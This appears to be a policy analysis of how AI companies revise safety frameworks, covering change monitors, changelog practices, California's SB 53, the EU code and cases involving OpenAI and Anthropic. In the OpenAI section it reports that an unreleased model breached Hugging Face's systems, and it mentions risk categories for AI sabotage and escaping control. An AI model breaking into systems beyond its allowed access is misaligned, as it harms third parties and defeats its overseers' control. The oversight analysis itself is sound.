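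ConductAtlas has also reworded records without withdrawing them. On 7 October it rewrote the description of a June change to Anthropic's privacy policy, removing a tally of 23 sentences added, 9 removed and 63 modified. It kept the earlier description underneath, with the date and a note of what it had changed, which AI companies often don't do when they revise their frameworks.

### Who judges the difference

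ConductAtlas uses Anthropic's Claude models to rate how severe a change is. The company acknowledges that these ratings contain errors, especially for unusual documents. It describes itself as independent of the companies it tracks, but Anthropic is one of them, so Claude rates changes to its own maker's policies. There is no evidence that the ratings favour Anthropic. A customer could check by having another company's model rate the same changes.

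The criteria are a bigger problem for anyone who follows safety frameworks. ConductAtlas rates a clause by its effect on users, including the rights they give up, whether they can opt out and how much money is at stake. These criteria suit privacy policies, but if the imaginary developer stopped testing its models for chemical weapons, no customer would lose rights or money. One criterion, how much discretion the company keeps, would pick up a change from "will" to "may", but the others would lower the rating. By default, ConductAtlas' *Policy Drift Analysis* for Anthropic hides low-severity changes, and on that setting it counts three changes since March 2026. A weakened safety promise with a low rating would not appear there.

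The Midas Project, which describes itself as a watchdog nonprofit, relies instead on its staff, who choose the cases and write the analyses for its Watchtower dashboard. The dashboard logs changes to AI companies' safety policies and cases where the group believes a company broke its own rules. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sorts recent findings by whether the company evaded, ignored or changed its rules. A diff shows only changes to the rules, so for the other cases staff compare the text with what the company did and sometimes ask the company for an explanation, as they did with Google over a model it released in February 2026.

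This approach is much more informative, because someone who understands the frameworks can tell that a deleted sentence mattered or that a company has moved a promise into a weaker document. But Watchtower's entries are a selection. Gallagher reports "a consistent pattern" of commitments giving way when they conflict with releasing a model, without giving the number of policies staff checked, the rate at which companies weaken them, or a test of whether a second reader would classify the cases the same way. The Midas Project also campaigns for stricter rules, so it has a reason to look harder for weakened promises than for strengthened ones. These limits don't make any single entry wrong, and anyone with both texts can check it, but they make the number of entries about a company a poor guide to how often it changes its policies.

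Projects that depend on people can also stop when those people move on. Zach Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch by himself, without funding. He listed actions that AI companies should take for safety and scored several companies on them. The project was more a scorecard of company practice than a log of edits, but outsiders could use it to see what each company had promised. In his forum profile, Stein-Perlman now lists AI Lab Watch under "Previously" and gives his current work as researching donation opportunities, so the scores are best read as a record of the period when he made them.

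### What monitors miss

A monitor checks only the addresses on its list, and a company's lesser-known documents may be missing from it. ConductAtlas lists 17 documents for OpenAI but only one for Google DeepMind, and that one is marked "Monitoring pending" with no clauses extracted. Google DeepMind could edit a policy without triggering an alert, even though ConductAtlas lists the company as a monitored platform.

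New addresses cause a similar problem. Suppose a monitor watches the imaginary developer's framework at an address ending in "framework-v1.pdf", and the developer uploads its next version as "framework-v2.pdf". The old file stays online, and the monitor reports every day that nothing has changed. Watching the page that links to the PDF would help if the extractor keeps the link. ConductAtlas's new extractor ignores page titles and link labels. This removes most of the false changes in the table above, but it could also hide a link that changed from "Read version 1" to "Read version 2". It is safer to follow each link from the policy page, fetch the PDF and compare its text.

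Monitors also start late. The Bremen collection began almost three months after the last of the nine file replacements that Zhu found, and ConductAtlas began monitoring Anthropic only in March 2026.

Another limit is that software compares only wording, so it doesn't show whether a policy's meaning has changed. A diff marks "will" becoming "may" and "color" becoming "colour" in the same way, as one word replaced by another. A rule's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. The imaginary developer could leave "We will pause training if a model crosses the threshold" untouched and raise the threshold in a separate technical document. A monitor that followed only the framework would report no change, even though the developer could now train a more dangerous model without pausing.

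Companies can also change what their models do without editing any policy. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents AI Watchman, a system that tracks over time which of more than 400 social issues models refuse to discuss. The team tested it on GPT-4.1, GPT-5, OpenAI's service for screening text, and DeepSeek in both English and Chinese, and found evidence that it can detect unannounced changes in company policy. The method suits rules on what a model may say, since anyone can test these by asking questions, but it would not reveal whether a company had stopped testing its models for biological weapons risks. A change in refusals is also ambiguous, because retraining can make a model more or less willing to answer without anyone at the company deciding to change the policy.

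## Companies' own changelogs and the laws that now require them

Archives and monitors can show that a company changed a rule, but a watchdog has to read what the company published about the revision to find out whether it disclosed the change. Companies publish anything from a marked-up copy of the whole document to nothing. California and the European Union now require some companies to explain their revisions, but neither requires them to list every commitment they changed.

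### Four forms of account

Zhu sorts the accounts into four forms. A redline is a marked-up copy showing every textual difference. An itemised changelog lists individual changes, and a narrative account describes the revision in prose, usually in an announcement post. The fourth is for revisions with no account. The table covers the 19 revisions in which a company issued a new labelled version. It leaves out the nine files that companies replaced under an existing label.

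| Form | Revisions | Who published it |
|---|---|---|
| Redline | 5 | Anthropic (versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4) |
| Itemised changelog | 6 | Anthropic (2.0 and 2.1), OpenAI (2), Google DeepMind (3.1), Meta (2), Microsoft (2026) |
| Narrative | 4 | Anthropic (3.0), Google DeepMind (2.0 and 3.0), Naver (2.0) |
| None | 4 | xAI (all four of its revisions) |

Anthropic is the only company that publishes redlines, and it has done so for five of the eight revisions to its safety policy (Zhu counts seven revisions in the main text but lists eight). The policy's web page links to earlier versions and includes a dated note on each revision (Anthropic, 2026). The policy document ends with a changelog that goes back to 2023.

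Anthropic's changelog entry for version 3.4, from July 2026, is a good example of how a company can disclose a change, because it gives the old rule, the new rule and the reason. Anthropic used to share its unredacted Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, with all staff who had regular security clearance. It must now share them with at least 200 employees, because it considers some of the material too sensitive to circulate more widely as the company grows. Readers can see from the entry that fewer people may now read the full reports.

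The changelog entry for version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's largest revision, is much less detailed. It describes the version as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a blog post for a summary. In that post, Anthropic (2026) says it will discuss "some of the thinking behind the changes". Under the previous version, Anthropic had promised to record the differences in the changelog, and linking to a post about its thinking is a weak way to keep that promise. Zhu counted 86 material changes, so a list of them would have been long but readable.

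OpenAI appended a change log of twelve numbered items to version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Google DeepMind announced versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework in blog posts, then added a bulleted section called "Past Updates and Changes" to version 3.1 in April 2026.

Google DeepMind's post about version 3.0 shows how a general description can mislead. The company wrote that it had "sharpened" the definitions of its capability levels, the points at which a model's abilities call for stronger protection. Version 2.0 had defined one level as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 compares progress with "historical rates", without a multiple or dates, so outsiders would find it harder to tell when a model had reached that level. The new definition also covers only a model that "has been" used to speed up AI development, where the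 old one said "can or has been". On its face, a model with the ability no longer qualifies until someone uses it that way. Zhu's note on the change discusses only the missing numbers.

For xAI's four revisions, Zhu looked for a changelog, a version history, a post or a statement, and found none.

### Checking an account against the text

To check a company's account of its changes, a reviewer first lists every commitment in the old version of the policy and finds the passage in the new version that covers the same subject, even if the company has moved or renumbered it. The reviewer then looks for commitments in the new version that have no counterpart in the old one, and marks which differences are material. For version 2 of OpenAI's policy, Zhu traced 41 old commitments and found 42 material changes, ten of them additions.

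The reviewer only then checks whether the company's account reports each material change and its direction. Starting with the account would be quicker, but it would draw the reviewer's attention to the changes the company chose to list.

| Company | What changed | What the company published about it | Zhu's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Item 11 of the change log states this | Announced |
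| OpenAI | Models derived from a less dangerous model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures | Nothing | Silent |
| OpenAI | A promise to keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments became a discretionary clause on outside evaluation | Nothing | Silent |
| Meta | For a model at the "high" risk level, the rule went from not releasing it to releasing it with protections | The change log gives the old and new rules | Announced |
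| Naver | It dropped its goal of evaluating systems every quarter, and sooner after a sixfold gain in performance | A press release reports that new criteria replace "a single performance-based criterion" | Announced |

OpenAI put the rule about derived models in a footnote, and someone who read all twelve items would not know about it. The rule covers models that were distilled (trained on the outputs of another model), fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose) or quantised (compressed by storing numbers less precisely), provided the original was below OpenAI's "High" level of capability. The change might be sensible, since a compressed copy of a harmless model is usually harmless too.

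Meta's one-line changelog entry makes clear that the company loosened its rule. A company that openly discloses a change passes the test for silence, even if the change severely weakens its policy.

Another reviewer could reasonably call the Naver change partially announced, because Naver disclosed in the press release that it had dropped its performance trigger but not that it had also dropped the quarterly evaluations.

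A reviewer also has to collect everything the company published about a revision, because the accounts can differ. For version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic's web page and the changelog inside the document both describe a new commitment to reconsider its capability thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. Only the changelog mentions that Anthropic also dropped an older commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current level.

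Anthropic's web page and changelog also describe version 3.1 differently. On the web page, Anthropic lists two "minor updates" and writes that neither significantly changes the substance of the policy. In the changelog, it lists three updates and acknowledges that one "involves some substantive changes". The update missing from the web page concerns how Anthropic uses its employees' feedback on Risk Reports.

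Zhu traced this revision in full and found five material changes among 61 commitments. Anthropic's redline marks all five. The changelog mentions the change to employee feedback but not whether the rule became stronger or weaker. Neither the changelog nor the web page mentions another of the five, a change to when a Risk Report must include a model that Anthropic uses only internally. Without the redline, an outsider would have had to compare the full texts to find that change.

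### What California requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires each "large frontier developer" to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the company updates it, including any criteria that trigger an update. A large frontier developer is a company that has used or intends to use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that, together with its affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year.

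If the company makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and "a justification for that modification within 30 days". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act does not define a material modification. The Act does define words like "deploy" and "property".

The company therefore first decides whether a change is material. Zhu applies that word to each commitment, while the Act applies it to the whole framework. If the imaginary developer halved the frequency of its outside reviews, it could argue that this one change does not make a framework with dozens of commitments materially different, and publish no justification.

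The deadline also lets a developer begin following a looser rule on 1 March and publish it on 30 March. For those four weeks, the public would be reading a rule the company had already abandoned. Anthropic's own policy is stricter, because the company promises to publish a new version on or before the date it takes effect.

The Act also doesn't require a company to mark the differences between versions or keep old versions online. It lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must then describe the redaction and its justification, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

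A company that fails to publish a compliant document, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, by the law firm Steptoe, gives failure to publish or update the framework as an example of a violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue under the Act, though a watchdog that finds an unexplained change can publicise it or report it to the Attorney General. Gallagher argues that the maximum penalty does little to deter companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

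The Act also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A changelog that described a weakened pause rule as "minor edits for clarity" might violate this provision. An incomplete changelog would be harder to challenge, because leaving something out isn't always misleading.

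xAI's revision of 30 June 2026 shows how much depends on the undefined phrase. The previous version had set a numerical limit for releasing a model, which had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. In the new version, xAI wrote that it would apply acceptance criteria with a margin of security, and the MASK limit was gone. If xAI counts as a large developer and the revision was a material modification, the Act required a public justification by 30 July. xAI could answer that the change was not material to the framework as a whole, or that the new text justifies itself. Zhu found no account of the revision but does not accuse xAI of breaking the law.

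Lawmakers deliberately made SB 53 a light rule. It followed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A California Assembly committee analysis calls SB 53 much narrower than that bill and describes its approach as "very light-touch", relying on transparency to ensure safety.

### The European code and other state laws

According to Zhu, companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and write a changelog for each update, explaining how and why the framework changed. They must also send the update within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the rules.

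| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Anthropic's own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which changes count | A "material modification", undefined | Each update | Each update |
| What the company must provide | The modified framework and a justification | The update and a changelog of how and why | The new version and a record of the differences |
| Who receives it | The public | The AI Office | The public |
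| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days | On or before the effective date |

The European rule is stronger as written because a company has to describe how its framework changed as well as why, but a general description could satisfy it. Microsoft's changelog line about its "update cadence" arguably covers both without giving the direction of the change.

The AI Office receives successive versions of these files directly from the companies, so it can compare them without waiting for a crawler. A company could meet this duty without showing its changelog to anyone else, and outside researchers would still depend on whatever it chose to publish.

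New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require frontier AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, as Gallagher notes. Illinois enacted its own law in this area, SB 315, in July 2026. A company that complies with California's rule on revisions may not have met its duties in New York or Illinois.

Congress could also override these laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and in March 2026 the White House recommended legislation that would preempt state AI laws. Gallagher reports that the recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks.

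### Anthropic's second framework

SB 53 makes a company liable for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to be careful about what it promises there. Anthropic already had a detailed policy when the law passed, but it wrote a separate document to comply, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It published this on 19 December 2025, about two weeks before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out such a plan.

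The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, the risk of AI systems sabotaging work or escaping control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It sorts models into risk tiers and describes how Anthropic protects its models from theft and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic said in its announcement that it will use this framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulation. The Responsible Scaling Policy will remain voluntary and reflect what the company considers best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements."

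The Midas Project interprets the arrangement very differently. Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the Responsible Scaling Policy, because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding protections to them. On this view, Anthropic can abandon its detailed policy without legal consequences, while the legally binding framework requires little of it. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass.

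A company might keep a voluntary policy both to aim higher than the law and to avoid risking a fine each time it falls short. Whether this serves the public depends on whether the voluntary policy stays more demanding than the law. Two months later, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, which dropped the central commitment to pause. OpenAI also keeps two documents, having published its Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework in May 2026.

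Anthropic went further than California requires for revisions to its compliance framework. It committed to publishing a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. By July 2026 the changelog covered four versions, but the portal hosting the framework had the text of only one.

| Version | Date | Anthropic's changelog entry, condensed | Text on the portal |
|---|---|---|---|
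| 1 | 19 December 2025 | Initial version | Withdrawn |
| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | Revised the risk tiers in all four risk categories; introduced "nascent" tiers for harmful manipulation | Withdrawn |
| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Revised the thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons; minor terminology changes | Withdrawn |
| 2 | 24 July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research to match version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy; minor terminology corrections | Available |

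Anthropic's stated reason for version 1.1 was "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". That might well count as a justification under SB 53. But the entry doesn't show whether any tier became stricter or looser, and an outsider would need the withdrawn text to find out.

Readers can partly work around the problem for later versions of the compliance framework by using the Responsible Scaling Policy. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised that policy's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Thirteen days later it revised the equivalent threshold in the compliance framework, giving the same reason in nearly the same words. Anthropic published a redline of the May revision, so a reader can reasonably guess what changed in June. This doesn't work for version 1.1 of the framework, which came six days after Anthropic rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy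 without a redline.

The missing texts also make it harder to follow commitments from one document to the other. Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to planning security audits, with independent checks and tests by expert attackers. Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0 without mentioning the removal in its account of the changes. Zhu found a looser passage in the compliance framework, which describes Anthropic's security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed", and so classed the commitment as moved rather than deleted. But that passage comes from the July 2026 text, and Anthropic had removed the original commitment in February. The changelog records no edits to the section containing the passage, so it was probably there all along. Outsiders can't confirm this without the missing texts, so they have to trust the changelog.

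Anthropic's December announcement predates the withdrawals and doesn't explain them. The reason may simply be that the portal holds only current documents, which SB 53 permits. Still, Anthropic wrote in the announcement that the law ensures companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Its Responsible Scaling Policy page, which links to earlier editions, does more to prevent quiet abandonment than the law does.

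Anthropic's page of voluntary commitments describes the two frameworks together and lists the Seoul pledge among the related commitments. If the compliance framework is part of how Anthropic meets the pledge, the promise to be open about changes and the reasons for them covers that framework too.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law require "enumeration", meaning that a company would list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, so that readers can check the list against the text. Under SB 53, the imaginary developer could publish its new framework with the sentence "We revised our testing rules in light of experience." Under Zhu's proposal, it would have to write something like "Outside experts will now review our tests every twelve months instead of every six (weakened)."

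The main argument for the change is that a company can explain at length why it revised a framework without identifying what it revised. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words to explain version 3.0, by far the longest account Zhu collected, but that account omits many of the changes. Zhu also found no drop in silent changes after SB 53 took effect, although the comparison covers only eight revisions. Anthropic already describes some of its changes in the way the duty would require.

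Zhu acknowledges that a company could comply by publishing a redline that marks every edit and leaving readers to find the important ones. Even in Anthropic's small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, six of the 15 marked edits were editorial, such as the new date and version number. A redline of a complete rewrite would mark nearly every sentence. Zhu nevertheless writes that a redline would satisfy the duty, which seems to conflict with the requirement to state each change's direction. Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 does not state the direction of two of the five material changes. A better rule would require both a list of material changes, so that readers know where to look, and a redline, so that they can check whether the list is complete.

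A harder problem is deciding which changes belong on the list. If omitting a material change carried a fine, cautious lawyers would include every edit that might qualify, and the list could become as unreadable as a redline. If the company alone decided what was material, it could leave out the changes it least wanted to discuss. Writing Zhu's definition of a material change into the law would reduce disagreement but not eliminate it, since the Naver example shows that readers can disagree even with the old and new wording in front of them.

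The duty might also discourage companies from writing detailed frameworks. A company with 70 specific commitments would have far more to list, and more to explain to journalists, than one that promised only to manage risks responsibly. Gallagher's account of Anthropic's compliance framework is some evidence that companies respond to legal exposure by promising less, but it is one case, and Anthropic gives a different reason for the document. The exposure in that case also came from liability for breaking commitments, which SB 53 already imposes. A duty to list changes would add to that exposure only when a company revised its framework and left a change off the list.

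The opposite complaint is that a duty to list changes would achieve too little. Gallagher criticizes current law for letting companies weaken their commitments, and they could still do so if they had to list every weakening. Gallagher proposes that independent bodies write the standards, as in financial accounting. Gallagher also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who considers it a strength that SB 53 is not prescriptive, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to set the best standards. A duty to list changes is consistent with Ball's position, since companies could still write whatever rules they liked.

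Under the current rules, the AI Office could compare the versions it receives and ask signatories about changes missing from their changelogs. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update three definitions that determine which models and companies the Act covers. "Material modification" is not one of them.

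## Case reports: edits found by watchdogs, journalists and former staff

The law does not require companies to list every change, so outsiders often find unlisted changes one at a time, when someone who remembers the old text reads the new one. The best-documented cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic. To judge a case, a reader needs to know the wording before and after, who noticed the change and how, what the company had published about it, how the company replied to criticism, and whether it restored the old text.

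### OpenAI's tests of fine-tuned models

In the first edition of its framework, the beta of December 2023, OpenAI promised to test for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning a copy of a model on the harmful task itself, with its protections removed. A tester who only asks a model questions may underestimate what it can do. If even the fine-tuned copy can't help anyone build a weapon, the company can be more confident that the version it sells can't either.

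| Version | Rule on fine-tuned copies |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI will test base models and also "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" |
| April 2025 | Tests should reflect the access an attacker would have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released" |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made a previously required test optional for the company's main products, since OpenAI does not release their weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can fine-tune it. The old wording appears in a footnote to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post that analyses the revision.

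The new rule still requires testers to use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. OpenAI also lists "enabling finetuning" for customers as a change that can bring an existing model back within the framework's scope.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the change within a day of publication. He wrote on X that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). He added that he was "overall happy" to see the update, which OpenAI was not strictly required to make.

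OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), supports the word "quietly". In it, the company described a sharper focus, stronger requirements and clearer guidance. Item 6 of the change log covers the part of the framework that Adler was complaining about, but OpenAI wrote there only that it would "provide more detail" on how it draws out a model's full abilities. Readers would take that as an addition and have no reason to suspect that OpenAI had dropped a test. The company introduced the list with "Key changes include", so it never claimed the list was complete. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers not to rely on the list.

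Fortune's summary, that the framework "no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models", could also describe a different omission from the one Adler complained about. Adler was probably referring to the deliberately dangerous copies that OpenAI had promised to make for testing. The footnote on derived models, which Zhu classed as a silent change, concerns models that OpenAI produces by fine-tuning a weaker one. The change log mentions neither omission.

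The forum post also claims that OpenAI ignored its promises about fine-tuned copies and independent third-party audits of test results while those promises were in force. Under version 2, outside evaluation happens if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it, which the post calls "weaker but more honest". None of the twelve change log items mentions audits. If the post is right, the revision made the framework a more accurate description of OpenAI's practice, but it also removed the text that would have shown the company falling short.

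Goldman and Kahn quote no reply from OpenAI to Adler. The company did not restore the test when it replaced the file in June 2025.

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had determined that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at the "Critical" level until it has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI also wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Because the company announced the rewrite before publishing it, anyone can save version 2 now and later check whether the new version keeps the requirement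 to halt development.

### Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its ordinary models need ASL-2 protections. The stricter ASL-3 protections apply, for example, to a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. In the first edition of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Under that commitment, the company would have defined the next risk threshold before it had a model close to crossing it.

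On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The same day, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the policy then in force did not define ASL-4 and no longer included the 2023 promise to do so.

Anthropic replied before and after publication. A spokesperson first told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The spokesperson said that since then the levels had stood for increasingly strict sets of protections, and that Anthropic no longer had to define future levels in advance. The spokesperson also directed Lovely to the past versions and descriptions of major changes on Anthropic's website.

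Lovely then asked how much a commitment means if the company can walk it back without public scrutiny. The spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could update the policy "at any time", saying the company had "a defined process in place" and was "rigorous in how we refine and update our commitments". In that process, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose a change. The board then approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic describes as independent and set up to hold it accountable.

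After the article appeared, Anthropic contacted Lovely again to say that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely added this to the article and replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that show a model is nearing a threshold.

Evan Hubinger called the claim that Anthropic had not defined ASL-4 "false" when another forum user repeated it. Hubinger, who posts in a personal capacity, leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its safety work. He pointed to two thresholds in the policy and wrote that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against both, found it below them, and published the details. The other user apologised and withdrew the claim.

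Much of the disagreement comes from the word "define", which could refer to three different things.

| What Anthropic might have to define | The 2023 promise | The position at launch in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The abilities that would call for ASL-4 | Before training ASL-3 models | In the policy |
| The tests that give early warning | Before training ASL-3 models | Not set out in the policy, though Anthropic had run tests on Claude Opus 4 |
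| The protections that make up ASL-4 | Included only on a broad reading of "define ASL-4" | Left for a future update |

Anthropic described the weapons threshold as raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons programme. Hubinger's other example, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, required only ASL-3 security. ASL-4 was linked to the next threshold up, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

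It's also debatable whether Anthropic had "reached" ASL-3. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that its policy allowed it to release a model under "a higher standard than we are sure is needed", and that it had done so here. But the detailed version of the 2023 promise applied before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model, and by launch it could not rule out that it had trained one.

The May 2025 policy kept a weaker form of the promise. It required Anthropic to add any further thresholds it needed "in parallel with" upgrading a model's protections, whereas the 2023 text had required this work before the model was trained. Lovely was therefore right that Anthropic had dropped a commitment, though Anthropic had already done a good part of the work, as it said.

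### Which redline the journalist saw

Lovely also corrected the article to say that, although Anthropic's version history did not flag the dropped promise, a redline PDF linked on the same page discussed it. This seems to conflict with Zhu's list. The changelog records the dropped promise under version 2.1, from 31 March, but the redlines in Zhu's list begin with version 2.2.

Both accounts can be correct. When Lovely's article appeared, the only redline on Anthropic's policy page was eight days old and compared version 2.1 with version 2.2, so it could not show the deletion of a promise that was missing from both. But the policy document includes its own changelog, so Lovely was most likely shown the version 2.2 redline, with the older changelog entry at the back.

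If so, the change was not silent, because anyone who read the changelog on 31 March could have learned about it more than seven weeks before the launch. But the web page left it out, so people who relied on that page would have missed it. The spokesperson's answer didn't help much either, since the spokesperson pointed to October 2024, while the changelog lists the deletion under March 2025.

### The week before the Claude Opus 4 launch

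A commenter under Lovely's article pointed out a different edit, which Lovely agreed was more significant. The ASL-3 security standard defines which attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. Until 14 May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly employees working for a capable foreign government. In version 2.2, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all "sophisticated insiders", including employees with access to systems that process model weights. It launched Claude Opus 4 under the narrower standard eight days later.

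Anthropic had disclosed this edit in a note on its policy page, a changelog entry and a redline, so it was not silent. The commenter, an AI safety researcher, found it through those disclosures. The dispute is over Anthropic's description of it as "a minor revision".

The researcher argued that nobody outside the company could tell how many employees the exclusion covered. If it applied to everyone who could do more with the weights than send requests through a locked-down interface, it might cover a large share of the technical staff. The exclusion could also weaken the defence against outsiders, because criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic justified the exclusion by saying that stolen weights add little to the risk of amateurs making weapons, and that the risk from automating entry-level AI research doesn't depend on theft. The researcher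 replied that valuable models attract thieves for other reasons, and that ASL-3 security has to be good enough for every model up to the ASL-4 threshold.

The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic was about to break its own rule. If its security had already met the old standard, it had little obvious reason to lower the standard a week before the launch. The researcher offered innocent explanations too. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that cost too much to keep, or a late security review might have found a problem.

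Anthropic kept the exclusion for nine months and issued no further version until February 2026, when it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The new version also dropped the company's pledge to pause.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Anthropic and several other AI companies agreed to voluntary safety commitments proposed by the Biden administration, including security tests before releasing a model. Anthropic listed such commitments on its website's transparency hub. Around the start of March 2025, The Midas Project found that Anthropic had removed several, including pledges to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Anthropic appeared to have given no notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Commitments on reducing AI-generated sexual images of real people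 remained on the hub.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, responded that the company still intended to honour the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Anthropic had made them to the government, so deleting the list from the hub did not withdraw them. But a visitor who had not seen Clark's remark could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had lost interest in research on bias.

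This was the clearest unannounced edit of the four cases. It is harder to say whether the change was material, because that depends on whether the page created an obligation or only recorded one. Clark's statement was about what Anthropic would do, and it is unclear whether the company restored the deleted text.

### Rules on weapons and military use

Two older edits attracted more press attention than any change to a safety framework. One was OpenAI's removal of a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, which The Intercept reported in January 2024. The new version still prohibited using OpenAI's products to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI had presented the revision as a way to make the policy easier to read. After the report, it said that some national security work was consistent with its mission, and it did not restore the ban.

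In February 2025 Google revised its company-wide AI Principles, published in 2018, and removed a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. In a blog post about the revision the same day, two executives argued that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security. The post gave a reason for this kind of change, but readers had to compare the two texts to see exactly which promises Google had removed. Google left the new text in place.

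### Usage policies in autumn 2026

By contrast, Anthropic published its latest usage policy at least 34 days before it takes effect, which gave customers time to read it and object. ConductAtlas recorded the new text on 9 October 2026, and the effective date is 12 November. The revision divides the requirements into three categories and changes how Anthropic describes enforcement.

The tracker's front page shows how unusual that was among the changes it found around the same time.

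| Company and document | Date on the new text | Date ConductAtlas recorded it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy | 12 November | 9 October | Requirements sorted into three categories |
| Mistral AI, commercial terms | 25 September | 26 September | Fewer circumstances in which customers can object to updates |
| Synthesia, privacy policy | 1 October | 2 October | Audio and video named as content that users submit |
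| Cursor, privacy policy | 11 October | 12 October | Wording on payment information |
| xAI, terms of service | 12 October | 16 October | A new company name and compulsory dispute resolution in Texas |

Of the five changes, ConductAtlas recorded only Anthropic's before the date on the document. The other companies may have emailed their customers earlier or posted the new text on a page the tracker did not watch. ConductAtlas has also reported false changes before, which is another reason to treat these entries as leads to check. If the Mistral AI entry is accurate, it is the most important of the five for anyone who follows silent changes, because advance notice is less useful to a customer who can no longer object.

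In October ConductAtlas also recorded that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had deleted a statement that it does not sell or share personal data for certain kinds of advertising. The deletion doesn't show that Cursor now sells or shares data in this way. To find out, someone such as a journalist would have to ask the company, which a monitor cannot do.

### Why cases cannot be counted

A well-documented case proves that a company changed a particular rule, and often reveals information that comparing texts could not. Outsiders learned how Anthropic interpreted "define ASL-4" because Lovely asked. They also learned that the company considered its 2023 policy outdated and believed a formal process for making changes answered the worry about broken commitments. Publicity had less effect on the policies themselves, and no company restored the old wording in any of the framework cases.

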